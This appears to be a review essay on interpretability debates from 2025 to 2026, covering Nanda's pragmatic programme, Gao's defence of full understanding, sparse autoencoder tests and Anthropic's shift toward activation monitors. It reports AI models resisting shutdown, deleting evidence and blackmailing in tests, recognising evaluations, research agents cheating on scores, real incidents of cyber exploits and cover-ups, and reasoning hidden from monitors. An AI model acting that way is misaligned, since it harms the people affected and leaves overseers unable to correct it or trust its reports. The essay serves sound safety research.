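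The team's North Star was to tell whether apparently misaligned behaviour is really misaligned or has a benign explanation. One commenter doubted that the explanation in this case was benign, because the model had still reasoned that avoiding shutdown would help it finish its task. The commenter argued that the new prompt showed only that the model gave more weight to explicit instructions. Nanda replied that resisting shutdown to finish one assigned task differs from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that he no longer saw any evidence of that tendency in this case. The commenter thought the same reasoning, applied to more tasks, would produce the general tendency.

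### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and evaluation awareness

Nanda's favourite example was Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Anthropic put the model in invented situations where it could act unethically. The measured rate of misaligned actions was 0%, but the model was also much better than its predecessors at recognising tests, so the score might reflect that ability more than good values. The usual remedy is to make tests more realistic, but this is hard, partly because models can recognise text that another model wrote.

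Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used steering vectors instead. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, one of them came from two sentences, the first describing an AI being tested and the second an AI talking with a user. The researchers subtracted this vector from the activations while the model worked, to steer it away from the idea of a test. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant at a company and had the chance to delete evidence of misconduct. It normally refused emphatically, without mentioning a test, but with the vector subtracted, it deleted the files. Across the scenarios, steering raised the rate of misaligned actions to about 8%.

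Nanda's team had expected SAEs to make it easier to steer a model away from an abstract concept like this, but they worked no better than a vector from a single pair of prompts. In his talk, Nanda called the field's work towards near-complete understanding useless for this problem, which goes a little too far. Anthropic also ran longer tests in which another AI model questioned Sonnet 4.5 over many turns, and an SAE latent labelled "Fake or suspicious content" was one of the two directions whose suppression increased several kinds of bad behaviour. That latent was also among those that had become more active on unethical-opportunity tests during training, which gave the researchers some reason to think it mattered even before they steered with it.

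The 8% figure has a possible confounder, because the vector might contain something related to good or bad behaviour as well as evaluation awareness. Subtracting it could make a well-behaved model misbehave, and the result would not be evidence of how the model acts when it thinks a situation is real. Nanda's team did not believe this had happened. Anthropic could not rule it out but considered it unlikely, because neither the sentence pairs nor the descriptions of the latents referred to ethics. In the longer tests, the strongest effects were also much larger than those of random SAE directions. Steering might still have impaired the model's reasoning, since the model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which was unusual.

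The 8% was still below Sonnet 4's figure of about 11% on the same scenarios. The effect of steering also varied between tests. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, it raised misaligned actions from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for the older Claude Sonnet 4 without steering. On a test about financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained part of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour and that the model had also improved in other ways. Nanda's team wrote that interpretability researchers had fixed Anthropic's broken ability to evaluate the model, but it would be more accurate to say they had partly fixed it.

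### Lindsey's way of working

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the Sonnet 4.5 work started with a question rather than a proxy task. Lindsey's team of five wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and found that it blackmailed more. They usually take an interesting question or behaviour, try whatever tools they have on it, and follow their curiosity until they understand it. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way, and is wary of focusing on them too much.

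In the audit, for example, if the researchers had searched for the vector that produced the most misbehaviour, the misalignment rate would no longer have measured how misaligned the model was. They could safely aim to suppress evaluation awareness, but several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone, so they had to explore further to find out why the vectors differed. Another project, led by Christina Lu, began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?" and went a month or two without a clear goal. The researchers eventually found a direction that seemed to represent the model's assistant character, and could then test whether strengthening it made the model harder to jailbreak. Nanda's team conceded that this project might have failed if it had begun with a proxy task.

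Nanda's team gave two reasons why this approach could work for Lindsey's team. Its members are among the first people to study the internals of new frontier models and can see private training records, so they are likely to find something interesting wherever they look. They also have unusually good judgement about which leads to follow. Nanda's team thought few readers would have both advantages. Access alone doesn't seem to be enough, because Nanda's own team explored Gemini 3 Pro's training transcripts and found the work much less productive before it had a North Star in mind.

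### When the proxy drifts from the goal

A measure often stops tracking what people care about once they optimise for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Nanda's team gave the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark of such admissions but miss strategic deception. The team recommends continually asking how success on the proxy task could fail to mean progress toward the North Star, testing on different data, and changing the task when it stops being informative. If no decent proxy exists yet, the team thinks researchers should usually wait for more capable models.

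This works only if the researchers notice the drift. A reader of the post pointed out that prefilling might work on current models because they are not looking out for it, and expected it to fail on smarter ones. He suggested testing prefilling on a model organism that had been taught about the trick. Nanda agreed that model organisms are useful for narrow questions like this one, but preferred to use a real model whenever one shows the relevant behaviour.

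Alignment training provides a clear case of drift. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied tests in which Claude Sonnet 4 could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, which it did 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant always behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. Better responses, which included more reasoning about ethics, lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of them to about 1%. But training on test-like cases did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. The researchers called this training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

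The group then tried conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. These look quite unlike the tests, where the AI itself has to act. With 3 million tokens of these conversations, the model did as well on the tests as it had with about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and it did better on a broader alignment assessment.

Kutasov and colleagues also disclosed that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on test-like scenarios. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations very different from its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. So Sonnet 4.5's perfect score before steering may have come partly from training on similar scenarios.

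In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their experiment set the metrics in advance and let Claude choose the method. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and privacy violations, in small open models. They searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes, checked the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or use data from the benchmarks.

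Each failure had three to five benchmarks. If a model's score on benchmark $b$ was $s_b^0$ before training and $s_b$ afterwards, on a scale where 1 is perfect, the method closed this fraction of the gap:

$$c_b = \frac{s_b - s_b^0}{1 - s_b^0}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, $(c_1 c_2 \cdots c_n)^{1/n}$. This makes it hard to score well by exploiting one easy benchmark. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 60%, but its geometric mean is zero. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

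For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced bad behaviour in nearly all the audits the researchers ran with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to draw out misbehaviour in another. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise. These results support Nanda's reply to the drift objection, but only for researchers who use several different proxies and keep some tests that nobody optimises.

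Some of the unseen benchmarks were fairly close to the ones the agents had worked on. The one for power seeking, for example, used new games from the same collection. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five, and the check for lost abilities was too coarse to reject drops of that size. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Opus 4.8. This closed 65% of the gap, against 72% for the released model, but the training optimised the Petri score itself, so the result is weak evidence that the improvement would carry over.

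### What the argument assumes

The case for pragmatic interpretability depends partly on wanting research to produce useful results within about ten years. Nanda's team would favour frequent feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because it thinks long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps. But it gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five years. Someone confident that there is much more time has less reason to abandon a slow programme, since research can take more than ten years to become useful, as the microscope did in Olah's account of its history.

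The programme also depends on the first dangerous systems being fairly similar to today's language models. If they are not, success on Claude or Gemini may not carry over. The team points out that such a difference would undermine almost all empirical safety research, and that the habit of trying hard to understand the newest models can adapt to change. It concedes that basic science would then look more attractive, particularly on questions that have mattered for years across different kinds of network. One of its examples is superposition, which Olah had put first on his list.

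Evaluation awareness persisted in the next models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models had, though with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Reading a model's reasoning, which was enough to explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown, may not keep working. In the August study, Anthropic caught the research agents cheating in 2.4% of the transcripts it checked, mostly by retraining the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tended to write down its intentions, but warned that future models might not.

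## The defence of full understanding, and Anthropic's change of priorities, December 2025 to December 2026

Within a week of Nanda's programme, Leo Gao of OpenAI published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a defence of trying to understand networks completely. Nanda and Lindsey had commented on drafts of it. Gao said the views were his own and not necessarily those of OpenAI's interpretability team.

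Gao's first argument is that the same behaviour can have more than one explanation. A model that means well and a model that is waiting for a chance to do harm may write identical answers. He compared studying behaviour to looking for a bug in a program by making it print messages as it runs. Each message gives the programmer a little information, but together they may give a misleading picture. A debugger shows what is happening inside the program, and programmers who switch to one often discover that several of their assumptions were wrong.

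Gao's second argument is that AGI will probably look very different from current models, so knowledge that applies only to current models may not help much. Someone who understands why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will stop working. Gao compared working without that understanding to changing a program's settings until a fault goes away. He wrote that many pragmatic methods will definitely break at some point, and that their users are hoping they last long enough. The narrow gains from training Sonnet 4.5 on test-like scenarios are a fair example of the danger.

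### Measuring progress towards full understanding

Nanda's team doubted that ambitious research gets enough feedback to stay on course. Gao thought the feedback was surprisingly good, and described two ways to test an explanation. For a feature, researchers can write down when they think it activates, use only that description to predict its activations, and substitute the predictions for the real values in the model. If the model performs as well as before, the description was right. For a circuit, they can use causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. A drop in performance means the explanation has left something out.

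Gao admitted that the strongest measures anyone had come up with give "a score of precisely zero" to every existing technique. He saw this as room for improvement, and wanted the field to move to stricter measures step by step. But researchers can't compare two methods using a test on which everything scores zero, so in practice they have to use weaker tests. Nanda's team had already spent much of 2024 improving a weak measure that turned out to be little evidence of usefulness. Gao expected to find flaws in the measures and replace them, but he worried more about incentives, because a paper that adopts a stricter test will report results that look no more impressive than older ones.

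Gao's evidence of progress was his own group's work on circuit sparsity, compared with a well-known 2022 study of indirect object identification (IOI). IOI is the ability to finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The IOI circuit contains more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit has over 1,500, and the study didn't cover the layers that process each word separately. Gao's group explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, some 250 times fewer parts. He said that a person could often understand such a circuit fully in a day.

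Gao's group also tested its circuits a little more strictly than the IOI study did. Both replaced everything outside the circuit with average values to check that the circuit was enough on its own. The IOI study averaged over sentences of the same type, which can leave useful information behind, such as that the sentence is about two people. Gao's group averaged over all the model's training text. This test is still weaker than full causal scrubbing.

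Gao acknowledged a large caveat to the comparison, which is that the IOI researchers explained an existing model, while his group trained new ones to be easier to understand. Even in those, a neuron picked at random is much harder to interpret than the neurons in the circuits the group isolated. Gao guessed that the technique could be extended to existing models, perhaps one small slice at a time, and hoped for an interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018. He conceded that circuit sparsity cannot scale to the most advanced models, but thought researchers would learn how to handle larger models from patterns found in small ones. Nanda's team had written in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they saw no sign that inherently interpretable models would become cheap enough to use at that scale.

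### Whether anyone could understand a whole model

One commenter asked Gao what full understanding would mean. If it means that a particular person can answer any question about the model, the commenter thought it was unattainable, because a model contains more detail about the world than anyone can hold in mind. Giving the person plenty of time for each question doesn't solve this, because being certain of an answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it, which again requires knowing the whole model.

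A more modest aim would be answers that are much more reliable than those of pragmatic methods, though not certain. The commenter had once been more optimistic about this, but even this aim had proved hard, because models can compensate when researchers disable a part, and some attention heads work against the answer the model eventually gives. The commenter also asked why work with this more modest aim should be called ambitious rather than pragmatic.

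The two sides are closer in practice than this suggests. The commenter liked most of the projects Gao described and thought many of them were more likely to apply to very different future systems. Gao wrote that full understanding might not even be possible.

Another commenter gave a reason to pursue full understanding anyway. Pragmatic methods usually produce a signal, such as a probe's estimate that a model is lying, and developers then use the signal to choose or train better models. This rewards models whose lies the probe misses. Someone who understands where a lie comes from could correct its source, and the commenter expected that understanding to be harder for a model to evade. The argument is plausible, but the advantage is hypothetical until researchers understand lying that well in a realistic model.

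### The argument from curiosity

Richard Ngo objected to how Nanda's team wanted people to choose research. In a comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he was sceptical of its emphasis on theories of change, comparative advantage and work that produces benefits within ten years. He expected this kind of reasoning to steer people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. In what he called a provocative version of his claim, he said it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance for the greatest breakthroughs. He used Newton and Darwin as examples, and had made much the same argument to Segerie in 2023.

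*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by Chris Potts of Stanford University, lists some smaller examples from interpretability itself, in which studying networks led to better networks. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see what an image network responds to, and used it to find a design that set a new record. The later discovery of induction heads, which let a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, helped other researchers design new kinds of language model. These examples support Ngo's point that understanding can have unplanned uses. But they improved what AI can do, so they don't show that curiosity will produce safety methods, let alone produce them in time.

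Nanda's team agreed that someone who simply wants to understand networks has less need of a North Star, but thought that even this person should test each insight on an objective task. It was sceptical of long-term bets without such tests, writing that "Basic science without clear milestones feels like fumbling in the dark." Ngo's examples don't quite refute this. Newton could check his mechanics against the motion of the planets long before anyone used it to launch a satellite, and a correct prediction is a milestone in the team's sense. Ngo's objection is stronger against choosing topics for their usefulness, since nobody looking for a useful problem would have started by studying finches' beaks.

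A later essay, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, criticises the tests themselves. Interpretability researchers have to do the extra work of studying a model's internals, but they compete with methods that don't require it, such as reading the model's output. The essay argues that the work that continues is whatever beat the other method, whether or not it helped anyone understand the model. This is a real risk if the task is to sort harmful prompts from harmless ones. The risk is smaller for the tasks Nanda's team recommends to people who want understanding, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model.

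### New evidence on sparse autoencoders

The SAE experiments of 2024 and 2025 could not show directly whether SAEs had found a model's concepts, because nobody has a list of the concepts in a real model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore tested SAEs on artificial activations whose features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and made each activation by adding together about 20 of them at varying strengths. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and set it to use about 20 at a time, to match the artificial data.

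In the more realistic version, some features were up to 20,000 times as common as others. All four SAE designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them, including one that Nanda's colleague Rajamanoharan had introduced, found only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, found 43%. The frequencies imply that the most common 9% of features account for almost 60% of all appearances, so an SAE can reconstruct the activations well while missing nearly 3,000 rarer features. This is a problem for safety work, because the concepts that matter most to it may well be rare.

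Rarity is only part of the explanation. When Korznikov and colleagues made every feature equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, but the other three designs found almost none, even though they still reproduced about 67% of the variation. One of these designs found only three of the 3,200 features. A feature counted as found if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) So an SAE can rebuild activations fairly well from a largely wrong dictionary, a possibility raised earlier by the "red square" example. TopK's success shows that this failure is avoidable, at least in a simple case.

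The group then turned to real activations, mainly from the small open model Gemma 2 2B, and compared normal SAEs with deliberately handicapped ones. In one version the latents kept random directions throughout training. In another, the SAE could not learn what made each latent activate, beyond adjusting a threshold. A third let the directions move, but only while their cosine similarity with their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or more. The handicapped SAEs did nearly as well on the usual measures:

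| Measure | Handicapped SAEs | Normal SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reproduced | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How interpretable the latents seem | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The results show that high scores on these measures are poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts, which supports Gao's call for stricter measures. They don't prove that normal SAEs learn nothing, because the third version can still learn quite a lot. A latent in it that starts out perpendicular to a concept can turn until its cosine similarity with that concept is 0.6.

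In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Peng, Movva and colleagues tried to reconcile the failures of SAEs with their successes. They argued that SAEs may be worse than other methods for acting on a concept researchers already have in mind, but are especially good at revealing concepts nobody thought to look for. Nanda's team had reached much the same view by December 2025. It called SAEs powerful for unsupervised discovery, but recommended building a dataset when researchers have something clear to study. Anthropic researchers were still developing new kinds of SAE in June 2026, according to the company's *Circuits Updates* (2026).

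The artificial experiment shows a limit to what such discoveries can establish. If a latent points to something odd, researchers can check it by other means, as the Google DeepMind team did with the question marks in its harmless prompts. But a model may represent deception even if the SAE has no latent for it. That is a serious problem for anyone who hoped, as Olah had, to go through a complete list of features and rule out the dangerous ones.

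### Doubts about superposition

SAEs exist because researchers believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that this belief rested on a mistake he had helped to make. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, was one of Olah's co-authors on *Zoom In*. Their main example of this packing was a car signal that spread over neurons for dogs, which they took to mean that the network was storing the signal for later use. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network reads the signal back out, and that he knows of no other published circuit like it.

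He retrained InceptionV1 with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version. He also trained versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes, and found that neurons in the small ones represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixtures of unrelated ones. In early checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main function. A project he had started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

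Cammarata's percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job. He describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He counts these as related meanings, and he acknowledges that the percentages change with the threshold. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, Potts thought it was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. *Media Monitor* also said that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the best models' workings is understood.

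Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, since a person can know what a neuron responds to without knowing how billions of connections turn those responses into a decision. If Cammarata is right about superposition, researchers who want full understanding can study the network directly instead of through dictionaries. The failures of SAEs would then count against one tool, and much less against that goal.

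### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic, the company most closely associated with that goal, announced a change in its interpretability team's priorities on 3 December 2026. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically focused mainly on a long-term effort to understand networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had moved substantially towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also begun to study models' thinking at different levels of abstraction.

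One reason is that reading what a model writes may become less reliable for catching problems. The team found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concluded that developers urgently need to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations. In 2025, Nanda's team explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown by reading its written reasoning and then testing changes to the prompt. Written reasoning would offer fewer clues in a model that does more of its reasoning without writing it out.

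Claude and other models had also caused real incidents, aiming cyber exploits at real people and systems and trying to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Someone has to find out why and explain it clearly to the public. The team had put significant effort into such investigations, including one into an incident during cybersecurity testing with the UK's AI Security Institute. Lindsey argued that explaining these incidents often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which is a natural question for interpretability.

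The third reason is generalisation, meaning how training on some situations affects behaviour in others. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The exceptions are also puzzling. In May, Anthropic had reported that fictional stories about admirable AIs improved Claude's alignment, although the stories look nothing like the tests. If researchers knew what such training changes inside a model, they might be able to predict which methods will generalise. The team still plans to do basic science on this question and on how models think.

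Much of this agrees with Nanda. Full understanding is no longer the team's primary focus, and the team now chooses projects partly by how soon they can help. The team's horizon is much shorter than the ten years Nanda's team had in mind. Nanda's favourite example a year earlier was Lindsey's audit of Sonnet 4.5, so the update partly describes a change that had already begun. The change also fits Amodei's goal of detecting most model problems by 2027, which leaves little time for research without a deadline.

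Nanda's team changed course partly because ambitious work had disappointed it. Lindsey's reasons, however, concern what safety work now needs, and they would hold even if full understanding were still within reach. His concern about silent reasoning is close to Gao's first argument, that behaviour alone may not distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. Choosing urgent problems does not commit Anthropic's team to Nanda's procedure, since Lindsey had been wary of relying on proxy tasks. Olah, who is listed first of five names on the team's statement of priorities in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), does not seem to have replied publicly to Nanda's programme.

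### The Jacobian lens

Some candidate tools for monitoring silent reasoning come from recent basic research. In 2026, Anthropic described a "workspace" inside Claude that holds thoughts that don't appear in its output. The same research introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. For example, when a model answers "Austin" to a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a good lens would show "Texas" at a middle layer, even though the model never writes it. A linear probe could also find "Texas", but only if someone had thought to train one for it.

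A Jacobian is a table that records how much a small change in each input of a calculation would change each output. Here, the inputs are the activations at one layer, and the outputs come from later in the model. If $J_i$ is the table for one position in a text, the lens uses the average over a large number $N$ of positions:

$$\bar{J} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i$$

Some positions give very noisy tables, which spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, therefore sorted the activations at each layer into clusters, computed a separate table $\bar{J}_k$ for each cluster, and combined them with learned weights $w_k$:

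$$J^{++} = \sum_{k} w_k\, \bar{J}_k$$

In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. The result is still one table per layer, so J-lens users can switch to the new version, the J++ lens, without changing anything else.

This is traditional method-driven work, in which researchers make an existing tool cleaner, and it bears directly on a problem that Lindsey calls urgent. The same is true of natural language autoencoders, for which Anthropic trains Claude to translate its activations into ordinary text. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that the translator can make up thoughts the model never had, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given sentence. A monitor that made up thoughts could raise false alarms or offer an innocent explanation for a dangerous plan.

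Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that the J++ lens reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens or another improved version, the R-lens. They presented this as an early, informal result. A safety team would also need to know whether the lens catches hidden misbehaviour that a linear probe or a second model reading the transcript would miss.
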